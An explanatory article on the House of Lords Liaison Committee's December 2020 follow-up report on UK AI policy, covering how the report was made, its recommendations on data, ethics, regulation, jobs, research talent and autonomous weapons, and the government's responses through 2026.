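# "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency": the House of Lords follow-up report of December 2020

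## What was the report, and how was it made?

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* is a short report on the British government's artificial intelligence policy. The Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published it on 18 December 2020 as HL Paper 196. The committee concluded that the government had done well to create a range of AI advisory bodies but needed better coordination from the top, starting with a Cabinet committee (a group of senior ministers whose decisions bind the whole government) and a five-year strategy. It also judged that it was time to stop debating what the ethics of AI should be and start building them into working systems. The House's announcement, UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), gave these two points as the main conclusions.

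The Liaison Committee oversees the House's other investigative committees and does not specialise in technology. It took up AI to check what ministers had done about an earlier, much longer Lords report.

### The 2018 report

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the 13-member committee. The members consulted for almost ten months, according to *House of Lords*, an article on the technology news site IT Pro. They received 223 written submissions and visited several companies, among them Microsoft and DeepMind. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018.

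Its best-known passage is a set of five ethical principles. Paraphrased from UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, they are:

1. Developers should create AI for the common good and for the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should work in ways that are intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over data, whether they are individuals, families or whole communities.
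4. Every citizen should be entitled to an education that lets them thrive alongside AI, mentally and emotionally as well as economically.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted these principles to become the basis of an AI code covering every sector, which the UK could adopt first and other countries later. It preferred a code to a statute because it thought AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage". Existing regulators, it wrote, were best placed to deal with AI in their own fields, provided they had the resources and powers. The committee thought the principles could underpin legislation if it proved necessary. It also called for a national policy framework to coordinate AI policy alongside the government's industrial strategy, a forerunner of the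 five-year strategy that the Liaison Committee requested in 2020.

### Why the Lords needed a new procedure

The House appointed the 2018 committee as a special inquiry committee to study one subject, and it ceased to exist once it had reported. The government replied to its report, but no committee then remained to ask whether ministers had done what they said in the reply.

Critics pointed to this gap during an 18-month review of the Lords committee system, which ended in July 2019 with the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of House of Lords Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2019). That October, the Liaison Committee's chair, Lord McFall of Alcluith, explained the remedy to the House in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). The chair of a dissolved committee could ask the Liaison Committee to hold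 a few evidence sessions on that committee's recommendations. If the Liaison Committee agreed, it would co-opt that chair and three other former members, hear witnesses and publish a short report, to which the government would have to respond.

AI was the first subject to go through this process, as UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020) announced two days before the hearings. Four former members joined Clement-Jones, one more than the review envisaged: Lord Hollick, Lord St John of Bletso, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford.

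### From the first letter to the debate

McFall wrote to the science minister on 30 January 2020 to ask what progress the government had made on the 2018 recommendations. Then the pandemic arrived, and the reply took until 14 August. In it the minister, Amanda Solloway, answered a long series of questions grouped under the chapter titles of the 2018 report. The answers in Solloway (2020) mostly list activity, such as new teams, new guidance and sums of money. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, had built up a data and technology unit of about 25 people. One of the unit's projects used machine learning to rank documents by their relevance to merger cases.

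The organisations that recur throughout the follow-up report also appear in the letter. The Office for AI, a unit shared by the government's digital and business departments, coordinated AI policy and served as secretariat to the AI Council. The AI Council was a panel of outside experts from business, the public sector and universities who advised the government on AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a government body that advised ministers and regulators on the responsible use of data and AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute that works with universities across the country, had written the government's guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector.

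The hearings filled one morning, 14 October 2020, and everyone took part by video link. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020) lists nine witnesses in three sessions:

- **9.30, the present and predicted impact of AI:** Dame Wendy Hall, Regius Professor of Computer Science at Southampton; Michael Wooldridge, who holds a chair in the same subject at Oxford; and the economist Daniel Susskind, a fellow of Balliol College, Oxford.
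- **10.15, ethics, governance and regulation:** Simon McDougall, Deputy Information Commissioner at the ICO; Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute; and Roger Taylor, chair of the CDEI.
- **11.00, government AI policy:** Amanda Solloway, Minister for Science at the business department; Caroline Dinenage, Minister for Digital and Culture at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS); and Lorna Gratton, the DCMS director for digital and technology policy, who was also co-head of the Office for AI.

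The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research body that studies how data and AI affect society, partly by bringing members of the public together to deliberate about them.

McFall opened each session, then handed over to Clement-Jones. The five former members of the AI committee asked the witnesses all the questions. At the close of the third session, McFall explained that Clement-Jones and his colleagues would also draft the report and send it to the Liaison Committee for agreement and publication (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). The report appeared just over nine weeks later.

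The government formally replied to the Liaison Committee in February 2021 with Command Paper 390, DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The title is confusing because it names a committee that had not existed for almost three years, and the covering letter is addressed to Clement-Jones, not McFall. Dinenage and Solloway, who had both given evidence the previous October, signed the response.

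The last step, a debate in the House, took far longer. McFall's 2019 review had recommended that the House usually debate a committee report within three months, while the debate would still be relevant, and the notice of the hearings had promised a debate in the main chamber. Peers debated the report on 25 May 2022, 17 months after publication, in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and where members do not vote. Clement-Jones opened by thanking the Liaison Committee for the new procedure and, according to Hansard (2022), described the subject as "a moving target". Much of the speech covered developments since the report.

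### What the report contains

According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton in *House of Lords liaison committee report on AI published*, the report starts from the growth in the use of AI since 2018 in public services, including facial recognition by some police forces, and in projects set up in response to COVID-19. Its two main chapters are "Living with artificial intelligence", which covers the public, workers and regulators, and "Leading on artificial intelligence", which covers the machinery of government and the UK's standing abroad. Together they contain 17 numbered conclusions and recommendations, all of which DCMS reprinted in the response.

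| Chapter | Heading | Numbered conclusions and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Living with artificial intelligence | Public understanding and data | 19, 20, 21 |
| | Ethics | 32, 33, 34 |
| | Jobs | 45, 46 |
| | Public trust and regulation | 60, 61 |
| 3. Leading on artificial intelligence | The role of Government | 71, 72, 73 |
| | Chief Data Officer | 79 |
| | Autonomy Development Centre | 83 |
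| | The United Kingdom as a world leader | 95, 96 |

The 17 items are numbered by their paragraphs in the report, so the numbers are not consecutive. Some items make no request. In paragraph 71 the committee commends the government for its advisory bodies, and in paragraph 45 it notes that nobody had a clear sense of what AI would do to jobs. Other items contain several requests. In paragraph 61 the committee asks the ICO to create a training course for regulators, names three bodies that should contribute to it, asks the Office for AI to monitor uptake, and sets a deadline of July 2021.

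### The evidence behind it

Nine witnesses heard in one morning and one ministerial letter are thin evidence for 17 conclusions on subjects from data sharing to weapons. The inquiry's publications, listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, are the two letters, the members' declarations of interest, the report and the government response. The list includes no call for evidence and no written submissions, whereas the 2018 inquiry had 223 written submissions.

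One advantage of the format was that peers could take a complaint from one session straight into the next. In the second session, recorded in the Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Kind said that local authorities lacked the support they needed to put central government's AI principles into practice. Within the hour Baroness Rock had raised the point with ministers, and Gratton called it "slightly disappointing" and said the government needed to act on it. Exchanges like this put officials on the record and established fairly reliably which bodies existed, what they were working on and where well-informed people saw gaps.

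The morning was too short to settle disagreements, though. As the first session ended, Clement-Jones asked the three academics for a one-word answer on whether the UK was as internationally competitive in AI as it had been during the original inquiry. Susskind and Wooldridge said no, and Hall said yes. The House's announcement of the report also dropped a qualification that Wooldridge had made. According to the Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) for that session, he told the peers that AI would not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant, "but it will make people redundant". The announcement repeats only the first half, almost word for word, among the findings.

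The inquiry also drew on a small circle of people. Two of the five questioners, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, sat on the board of the CDEI, whose chair was a witness. Hall sat on the AI Council and chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose director was another witness, and Wooldridge was programme director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute. The members declared their interests in public, and experts in a young field tend to know each other. Still, the report commends the government's choice of advisory bodies and proposes more work for the CDEI, and some of the people who contributed to those judgements helped to run the bodies.

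No witness represented an AI company, a trade union, a local council or a police force, and the ICO was the only regulator to give evidence. The inquiry could therefore collect informed opinion on whether policy was working, but it had little means of testing that opinion against the experience of the people affected. Paragraph 83, on the Ministry of Defence's Autonomy Development Centre, has the least evidence behind it. No witness came from the ministry or discussed autonomous weapons, and the Prime Minister did not announce the centre until 19 November, five weeks after the hearings.

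## What did it ask for on data, ethics and regulation?

Eight of the report's 17 numbered items concern people's data, the ethics of AI systems and the regulators who deal with these issues. Much of the work these items called for fell to the CDEI and the AI Council, which could advise organisations but not compel them.

### Public understanding and data

When the Liaison Committee reported, most people had no firm opinion of AI. The committee cited a 2020 survey by the business department in which 28% of people were positive about AI, 20% were negative, 44% were neither and 8% did not know, according to the law firm CMS, which analysed the follow-up report soon after publication. At the hearings, however, Dinenage had told peers that people felt "deeply suspicious" of some parts of AI. The committee was worried about how well people understood what organisations did with their data, which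 is hard to judge from a survey of attitudes to AI.

In paragraphs 19 and 20, the committee asked the government to explain how AI systems use personal data rather than expect people to find out for themselves. It argued that people who understood this would be more willing to adopt AI and better able to challenge an organisation that used it unethically.

The witnesses all thought public trust essential but disagreed about whether privacy conflicts with the public good. In UK Parliament's transcript of the second session, Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute rejected the idea that people must choose between the two. Members of the public who took part in the institute's discussions were happy to have their data used in the pandemic response but also wanted their rights guaranteed. Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, thought that better methods, such as data trusts, could greatly reduce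 the conflict but never remove it, and that denying this would damage already fragile trust.

A data trust is an independent steward with binding duties, which decides who may use other organisations' data and on what terms. Suppose a company wants scans from ten hospitals to train a diagnostic system. Without a trust, the company negotiates with each hospital, and patients depend on the judgement of all ten. If the hospitals hand decisions about access to a trust, it sets the permitted purposes, approves or refuses each request, and can cut off a user who breaks the terms. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti proposed data trusts in their 2017 review of the AI industry for the government.

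The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes data sharing, worked with the government in 2019 on three data trust pilots, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. The legal work on the pilots led to the conclusion that trust law was the wrong legal form, because a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit and English law does not generally treat data as property. Contracts or a company's constitution can impose similar duties, so data trusts were still possible, but anyone who wanted to set one up had no ready-made model.

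The committee nevertheless asked the government in paragraph 21 to develop and deploy data trusts as Hall and Pesenti had envisaged them, and for the work to "pick up pace". By then, ministers had largely handed the work to the ODI. Dinenage told the peers that businesses worried about sharing confidential data with competitors, and that the government was happy for the ODI to take the work forward (UK Parliament's transcript of the third session). In the government response, DCMS gave no date for a working data trust. It pointed to the ODI's continuing work and to a project by the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute on legal frameworks for looking after data. It also cited a £2.6 million project on detecting online harms, which would examine whether data trusts could help. On public understanding, it referred to the National Data Strategy's aim of helping people become "responsible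 data citizens".

Data trusts were still at the pilot stage when peers debated the follow-up report in May 2022. Lord Clement-Jones complained of too little progress and asked for urgent guidance on legal structures (Hansard, 2022). Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the government, cited pilots on health and community data by the Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge, and more than £1 million for research on data trusts and data justice. By 2025 the government was focusing on large public collections of data. In June that year, a minister told peers that the need for readable, compatible data was the reason for the planned national data library and health data research service, according to Westminster Brief. Such a library can make data easier to use, but Hall and Pesenti's proposal was mainly about who should control access to data.

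Official reassurance was not always enough to win public confidence. In the 2022 debate, Clement-Jones described the evidence of Ben Goldacre, who had just written a review of health data for the government. Goldacre had opted out of a scheme for sharing GP records because he doubted its safety.

The request for active explanation was still unmet in 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, found that people are often unaware that organisations are using AI in ways that affect them. The Liaison Committee had wanted the government to lead by explaining, but the Joint Committee wanted the law to require organisations to disclose their use of AI wherever it could significantly affect people.

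### Ethics

By 2020, there was little disagreement about ethical principles for AI. Kind counted 100 ethical codes and guidelines published since the original Lords inquiry began in 2017, and saw general agreement on their content. The committee that ran that inquiry had contributed five principles. In paragraph 32, the Liaison Committee concluded that the task was now to build ethics into the development and use of AI systems.

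Fairness shows why this is harder than writing a code. Kind mentioned that summer's A-level results, when an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades after the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and said fairness can be defined in many ways. Taylor said an organisation can also choose among many measures of bias, and its algorithm will certainly fail at least one. A developer who has promised to be fair still has to decide which measure to use, who approves the choice and how to justify it to the people affected.

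Kind also told the peers that companies' internal ethics processes had failed to secure accountability or public trust. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's work, members of the public said repeatedly that they would trust a technology only if someone outside the organisation oversaw it. Kind cited the ethics committee at West Midlands Police, which included lay members and actively examined the force's technology. Canada had gone further and required public bodies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of a system's likely effects, before they bought or deployed it.

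In paragraph 34, the committee called for the CDEI to publish national standards in two frameworks, one for the ethical development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and one for its ethical use by policymakers and businesses. There are two because AI that is developed ethically can still be used unethically. For example, engineers might build a face-matching system that is equally accurate for every ethnic group, and a police force might still use it on a peaceful protest.

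The committee thought the existing public-sector guidance was too narrow. In a passage that Lord McNally read out in the 2022 debate, it wrote that the guidance was "not a foundation for a countrywide ethical framework". DCMS replied by citing more public-sector guidance, the Data Ethics Framework and the *Guide to Using AI in the Public Sector*. It neither accepted nor rejected the proposal for national standards. It said that the government was still considering what the CDEI should do in future, and listed three planned functions that did not include setting standards: monitoring AI, working with partners, and testing possible interventions.

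The response did contain one new commitment, that the Government Digital Service would explore a way to make the public sector's use of algorithms in decisions more transparent. In November 2021 the CDEI and the Central Digital and Data Office published an algorithmic transparency standard, a template in which a public body describes what a tool does, why it is used, what data goes in and what part people play in the decision. In May 2022 Clement-Jones said that there seemed to be no way of making central or local government comply, that there was little in the way of a public register, and that the Home Office still appeared to be "a law unto itself". The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024.

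This was real progress on openness, but it fell short of what the committee asked for. A transparency record gives the public information about a tool that a department has chosen. It sets no ethical threshold the tool must meet, and it does not apply to private companies, which the committee wanted its standards to cover.

The CDEI, which was supposed to write those standards, became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in February 2024. Clement-Jones told the House in 2022 that the follow-up report had urged a statutory footing for the CDEI, meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament, but none of the report's 17 numbered conclusions and recommendations does so. According to CMS, the Liaison Committee noted that the CDEI had to be able to work effectively and independently, while the proposal for a statutory footing came from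 the Committee on Standards in Public Life in February 2020. Clement-Jones had advised the latter committee's inquiry and may have confused the two reports, or he may have been thinking of a remark outside the numbered items. The government response contains no such recommendation.

### Regulation

In paragraph 60 the committee concluded that cross-cutting regulation, a single set of AI rules for every field, could not "currently" deal with the challenges of AI. It preferred sector-specific regulation, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, such as finance or medicine. The CDEI, the Office for AI and the ICO would help those regulators understand the risks.

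The witnesses gave several reasons for leaving AI to existing regulators. Lorna Gratton of DCMS argued that these regulators best understood what their own sectors needed, particularly in financial services. Simon McDougall of the ICO said that most of the hard cases involved personal data, so data protection law already applied, and that the ICO did not feel there was a big gap. He expected AI to be rather like cybersecurity, where many of the breaches the ICO sees come from basic errors such as outdated servers. Taylor, too, thought the larger problem was that organisations did not know how to apply existing laws.

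These are good reasons not to rush into legislation, but they do not show that cross-cutting rules would fail. CMS commented that the basis for the committee's conclusion was "not entirely clear" from the report. It also pointed out that the committee had said little about the European Union, where the European Parliament had adopted proposals for an AI regulation two months before the follow-up report came out. The laws that ministers relied on most heavily at the hearings, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act, apply across many fields and already covered parts of AI, so the choice was whether Britain needed more cross-cutting rules.

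Witnesses identified some areas where the law fell short. Taylor named social media, and Kind added facial recognition, for which the Court of Appeal had recently found the legal framework insufficient. But when Clement-Jones asked the government's witnesses for early candidates for new regulation, Gratton suggested none.

Kind did not want a rush to legislate either, but proposed a check that would apply across sectors. Researchers and developers should be free to experiment, but a technology should go through some form of quality assurance or "circuit breaker" to confirm that it was ready before it reached the general public. Kind said that companies were already, in effect, testing unfinished products on the public. Self-driving cars, facial recognition and medical AI would bring their benefits only if people trusted them, and Kind doubted that people would without a regulator's approval.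 But many machine learning systems keep changing after launch, as McDougall's evidence noted. A single check could therefore soon be out of date, and would need to be followed by monitoring.

The committee did not take up the idea. In paragraph 61, it asked for the ICO training course to give regulators' staff a grounding in the ethical use of public data and AI. It wanted the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute to contribute.

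DCMS passed the request to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, which would form a subgroup under the ICO to identify gaps and consider training needs. DCMS wrote that this "may result" in a course, but only after the group had consulted regulators about what they needed. It did not adopt the committee's deadline of July 2021. The committee had wanted the Office for AI to monitor uptake, but DCMS proposed that regulators report their own progress to the working group.

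The concern behind the request remained years after the deadline. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes a February 2026 hearing where the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether regulators had the resources, expertise and powers to protect people from harms caused by AI. By then, at least 13 regulators had responsibilities relating to AI, but none was dedicated to it.

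### General-purpose models and the argument over an AI bill

Sector-specific regulation works best when an AI system is used in only one sector. The medical regulator can oversee a program that reads chest X-rays, and the financial regulator can oversee one that scores loan applications. A general-purpose model can do both, as well as write software, mark essays and advise tenants. Each regulator may see how organisations in its own field use the model, but none is clearly responsible for the company that trained it, even though a single flaw introduced there can affect every use at once.

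In October 2020 the witnesses on ethics and regulation talked about facial recognition, social media and public bodies' use of algorithms, but not about such models. The issue was starting to come up by the debate of May 2022, when Clement-Jones opened by mentioning Gato, a new DeepMind system that could perform 604 tasks. Clement-Jones then said that "some horizontality" in regulation now seemed necessary, particularly for accountability and transparency. Lord Evans of Weardale, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, still preferred the sectoral model for most areas. Evans argued that AI would end up embedded throughout the economy, so regulators should treat it as part of the normal running of each industry.

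The government tried to combine the two approaches. Its White Paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for all sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. These gave the country the common set of principles that the Liaison Committee had thought it lacked. Existing regulators would apply them, at first without a new statute, so each could act only within the powers it already had.

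Parliamentary committees soon asked for more. In 2024 a Lords inquiry into large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, shows that the inquiry still expected sector regulators to do much of the regulating. The inquiry recommended giving some of them stronger powers to investigate and punish, and getting resources faster to the central teams that support them.

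The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised action on the most advanced models, but its AI bill was repeatedly delayed. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation was rumoured to be pushed back to the new year, and that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament). The following month a minister told peers that the government could not confirm the timing (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In June 2026 Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had sat on the original AI committee when it rejected AI-specific regulation, called for an immediate "cross-sector" AI bill. He condemned the existing approach as voluntary and piecemeal (Hansard, 2026).

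The fullest challenge to the view in paragraph 60 came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026. It had heard from witnesses including major technology firms and regulators, and its ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions gave it far more evidence than the Liaison Committee had collected in a morning. It found the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Its main objection, set out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), was that existing laws apply mainly when an organisation deploys an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users and not designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block a dangerous one. The AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, has no statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation.

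The Joint Committee proposed a bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. It would ban some uses, require prior approval for others, and oblige everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation using it, to take reasonable care to prevent harm. A single statutory body would oversee the rules and could set codes of practice and impose sanctions. Prior approval resembles the check that Kind suggested six years earlier, and the duties at later stages partly address McDougall's point about systems that change.

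Sector regulators would still have plenty to do under such a law, because a medical regulator, for example, knows far more than a general AI body about what counts as a safe diagnosis. But under the sectoral model, no one has authority over the developer before the product reaches a particular field. The Liaison Committee's judgement was defensible for the specialised systems its witnesses described, and the word "currently" left room to revise it. General-purpose models have since removed much of the basis for that judgement.

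The government has not accepted that conclusion. In its reply to the Joint Committee on 20 November 2026, it stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is separate from the Lords committee of the same name. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislated further.

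Burnham had already told the United Nations in September that Britain wanted to broker "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain plans to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's aims, including human control over AI, openness from developers about risks, and checks by independent experts. For now, the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations.

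There is a case for this order of events, because American and Chinese companies lead the development of AI and a British law would have limited reach over what they build abroad. But agreement may be hard to get. Hours before Burnham's speech at the United Nations, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States would resist attempts to restrain AI. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027. In early December 2026, the British government had no timetable for an AI bill.

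## What did it say about jobs, researchers and autonomous weapons?

Another five of the 17 numbered items deal with jobs, research talent and autonomous weapons. DCMS answered them mainly by listing things the government had already done or announced, and some of the information was already out of date.

### Jobs

The original AI committee had heard estimates that between 10% and 50% of jobs were at risk. Lord Hollick reminded the three academic witnesses of this in October 2020 and asked what had changed. Their replies, recorded in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), differ mainly over how fast jobs would disappear.

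Daniel Susskind thought the pandemic had increased the threat of automation, partly because it had caused a recession. In the United States, about 88% of the middle-skilled jobs lost over recent decades had disappeared within a year of a recession, though he warned that the pattern was weaker elsewhere. The virus also gave employers a new reason to automate, since machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate. The furlough scheme was temporarily holding this back. At one point the state was paying up to 80% of the wages of as many as 9.4 million workers. Susskind worried most about low-paid workers. Many of their jobs had been hard to automate because they involved dealing with people face to face or working with their hands indoors, but the virus spread in those same conditions.

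Wendy Hall was less pessimistic. Hall said the forecasts had overestimated how quickly jobs would disappear, since some companies were "not even digital, let alone using AI" and the pandemic had left many without money to invest. But the country was "nowhere near ready" on skills. It was also hard to prepare people for new office jobs, such as checking data for bias, because few of those jobs existed yet.

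Michael Wooldridge agreed more with Hall and expected AI to change most people's work rather than end it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had suggested that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists because software was better at reading X-rays. Wooldridge doubted that a single radiologist had lost a job to AI since then, because reading images is only part of what they do. But for call centres where staff mostly follow a script, he was "not at all optimistic" about jobs over the next 10 to 20 years.

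Although the effect on jobs was unclear, the committee concluded in paragraph 45 that change was certain and that complacency could leave people ill-equipped for it. In paragraph 46 it asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the gaps in their workers' skills. It also wanted a specific training scheme to help people work alongside AI and automation. This was sensible, because a list of vulnerable industries would have shown where to start retraining even if nobody could say how many jobs would be lost.

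DCMS did not say whether the AI Council would draw up the list. It cited a March 2019 estimate by the Office for National Statistics, made before the pandemic, that about 7.5% of jobs were at high risk of automation. It also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that automation and AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 but create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million. A worldwide total is little guide to whether a redundant worker in Sunderland will find a job as good as the old one. A peer had raised this problem two years earlier in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), saying that when unskilled and semi-skilled workers lost jobs to automation, the jobs that replaced them had so far been less secure and worse paid. The peer added that AI now threatened many of these newer jobs too, such as those in call centres,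 which employed a little under a million people.

DCMS did not offer a dedicated scheme either. Most of what it listed was general: free college courses for adults under the Lifetime Skills Guarantee, flexible loans, £2.5 billion for the National Skills Fund and £8 million for digital boot camps. The AI programmes, such as 1,000 more PhDs and 2,500 places on conversion courses, were mostly for aspiring specialists. The nearest thing to the committee's request was the Skills Toolkit, a set of free online courses. Caroline Dinenage had told the peers that it would soon include two on AI, one of them for beginners (UK Parliament). Online courses did not help the people who were not online, about 10% of British adults in 2018, according to a figure from the follow-up report that appears in Computer Weekly's *Government can't be complacent with AI, says Lords report*.

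In the 2022 debate, Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the boot camps and local skills partnerships but called them "greatly underresourced and only a patchwork". The Bishop of Oxford thought the government had done less about the right to an education for living alongside AI than about any of the original committee's other four principles (Hansard).

In June 2025, the government and a group of technology companies launched a scheme much closer to the committee's request, aiming to train 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030. In January 2026 they raised the target to 10 million. The short courses teach people to use AI tools at work, so they provide the training in working alongside AI that the committee wanted. They are less useful to people who have lost their jobs and need to train for different ones.

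### Research talent

In paragraphs 95 and 96 the committee called the UK an attractive place to develop AI, but said it would be a cause for "great concern" if the country became, or even seemed, less welcoming to top researchers. It wanted changes to the immigration rules to help AI research rather than obstruct it.

The concern about appearances came largely from Wooldridge, who spent a lot of time trying to persuade leading researchers to come to Oxford. They could earn an outstanding salary anywhere, so Britain had competed partly on its reputation as a stable, liberal and cosmopolitan country. Wooldridge said that reputation had taken "a bit of a battering", and that after Brexit the country had to avoid any suggestion that foreigners were unwelcome. Hall was more hopeful, because international students were still arriving to study AI during the pandemic, even from China, and leaving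 the European Union gave universities a chance to rethink the fees they charged students from around the world. Hall was more concerned about a shortage of people to teach these students.

These views help explain why Wooldridge and Hall gave opposite one-word answers on the UK's competitiveness at the end of the session. Clement-Jones had no time to ask for their reasons and promised to "unpack that at a future date". Ministers instead cited the Global AI Index, which ranked the UK third behind the United States and China. But a country can stay third while the leaders pull further ahead, so the ranking did not prove that the UK was competitive.

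DCMS began its answer with the Global Talent visa, which has no cap on numbers and does not require a job offer. Its response, dated 24 February 2021, described a scheme announced on 27 January that "will open on 20 February". Those dates were in 2020, so the visa had been open for a year and was already available when Wooldridge raised the problem at the hearings. DCMS seems to have copied an old announcement without changing the tense.

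The rest of the answer was stronger. The government was spending £20 million on fellowships for 15 AI researchers, part of a £50 million programme that officials had described at the hearings. DCMS also cited a survey by researchers at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, in which 35% of AI researchers named the UK as a likely place to work within three years, second to the United States at 58%. Nearly 70% of those based in the United States called visa and immigration issues a serious problem for working there. The figure for the UK was lower but still high, at 44%.

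DCMS also promised that the UK would join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, on terms equivalent to those of member countries. The UK and the EU had agreed this in principle in their trade deal of December 2020, but the UK's entry stalled in a dispute over trading arrangements for Northern Ireland. In May 2022 Clement-Jones warned that the lack of access could have "a huge impact" on Britain's international standing, and said there were still strong concerns about research visas. The UK's association took effect on 1 January 2024, three years into the seven-year programme. Until then, the government covered the grants of successful British applicants.

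### Autonomous weapons

The dispute over weapons began with the 2018 report. The Ministry of Defence then used "autonomous" only for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", as Airforce Technology reported. No existing weapon could do that, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The original committee warned that the definition was out of step with most NATO countries and made it harder to agree international law on these weapons, according to PoliticsHome's *Government risks 'stumbling into dangerous territory' over the use of 'killer robots'*. It asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree a new definition. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, welcomed the request in its statement *Lords AI committee*.

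The Liaison Committee returned to the problem in paragraph 83 after the Prime Minister announced the Autonomy Development Centre, which was to speed up the military's work on AI. The committee believed the mismatch with international partners would hinder the centre's work, and that correcting it must be the centre's first priority.

The choice of definition matters because it decides which weapons a promise or a treaty would cover. Suppose a drone searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises, while an operator watches over a video link and can call it back. DCMS printed a table of definitions in its response, and they give different answers for this drone:

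| Who | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the drone count? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Yes |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Non-Aligned Movement, a forum of states that speak collectively at the UN talks | It can select and engage a target without direct human control or supervision | Probably not, because the operator is supervising |
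| France | It has no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command | No |
| United Kingdom | No operative definition | No answer |

The UK had by then accepted NATO's definition of an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to achieve desired goals within set limits, and may do so unpredictably. DCMS acknowledged that this described broad categories of system, not weapons in particular. The ministry had no operative definition of lethal autonomous weapons. DCMS argued that there was "no common standard against which to align", and that international humanitarian law and existing rules on weapons development were enough.

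DCMS was right that there was no common standard, as the gap between the American and French definitions of autonomous weapons shows. The committee had asked for alignment with partners who did not agree among themselves. It had also given the job to a research centre, although settling official definitions is work for ministers. But the United States and France each had a definition, while Britain had dropped its unusual one without replacing it.

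Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, told the 2022 debate that this answer alone justified the warning about complacency in the report's title. He wanted an international ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and drew a comparison with the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. Courts had presumed that the software worked properly, and more than 900 sub-postmasters were prosecuted on that basis. Browne said the law needed the opposite presumption for lethal machines.

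The ministry published its defence AI strategy three weeks later, on 15 June 2022. An accompanying policy paper ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners quoted in Article 36's *New UK Government position on autonomous weapons* thought it significant that the government accepted there should be a limit, but complained that it gave little detail. By September a peer was asking what the phrase meant for officers deciding whether a particular weapon was acceptable (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022)).

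A new Lords committee, the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, then held the full inquiry into autonomous weapons that the original AI committee had thought the subject deserved. In December 2023 it proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be one that, once someone switches it on, can find and choose a target and use lethal force against it without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some independence in those functions. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee saw "no good reason" why the UK could not adopt a flexible definition when other states had done so.

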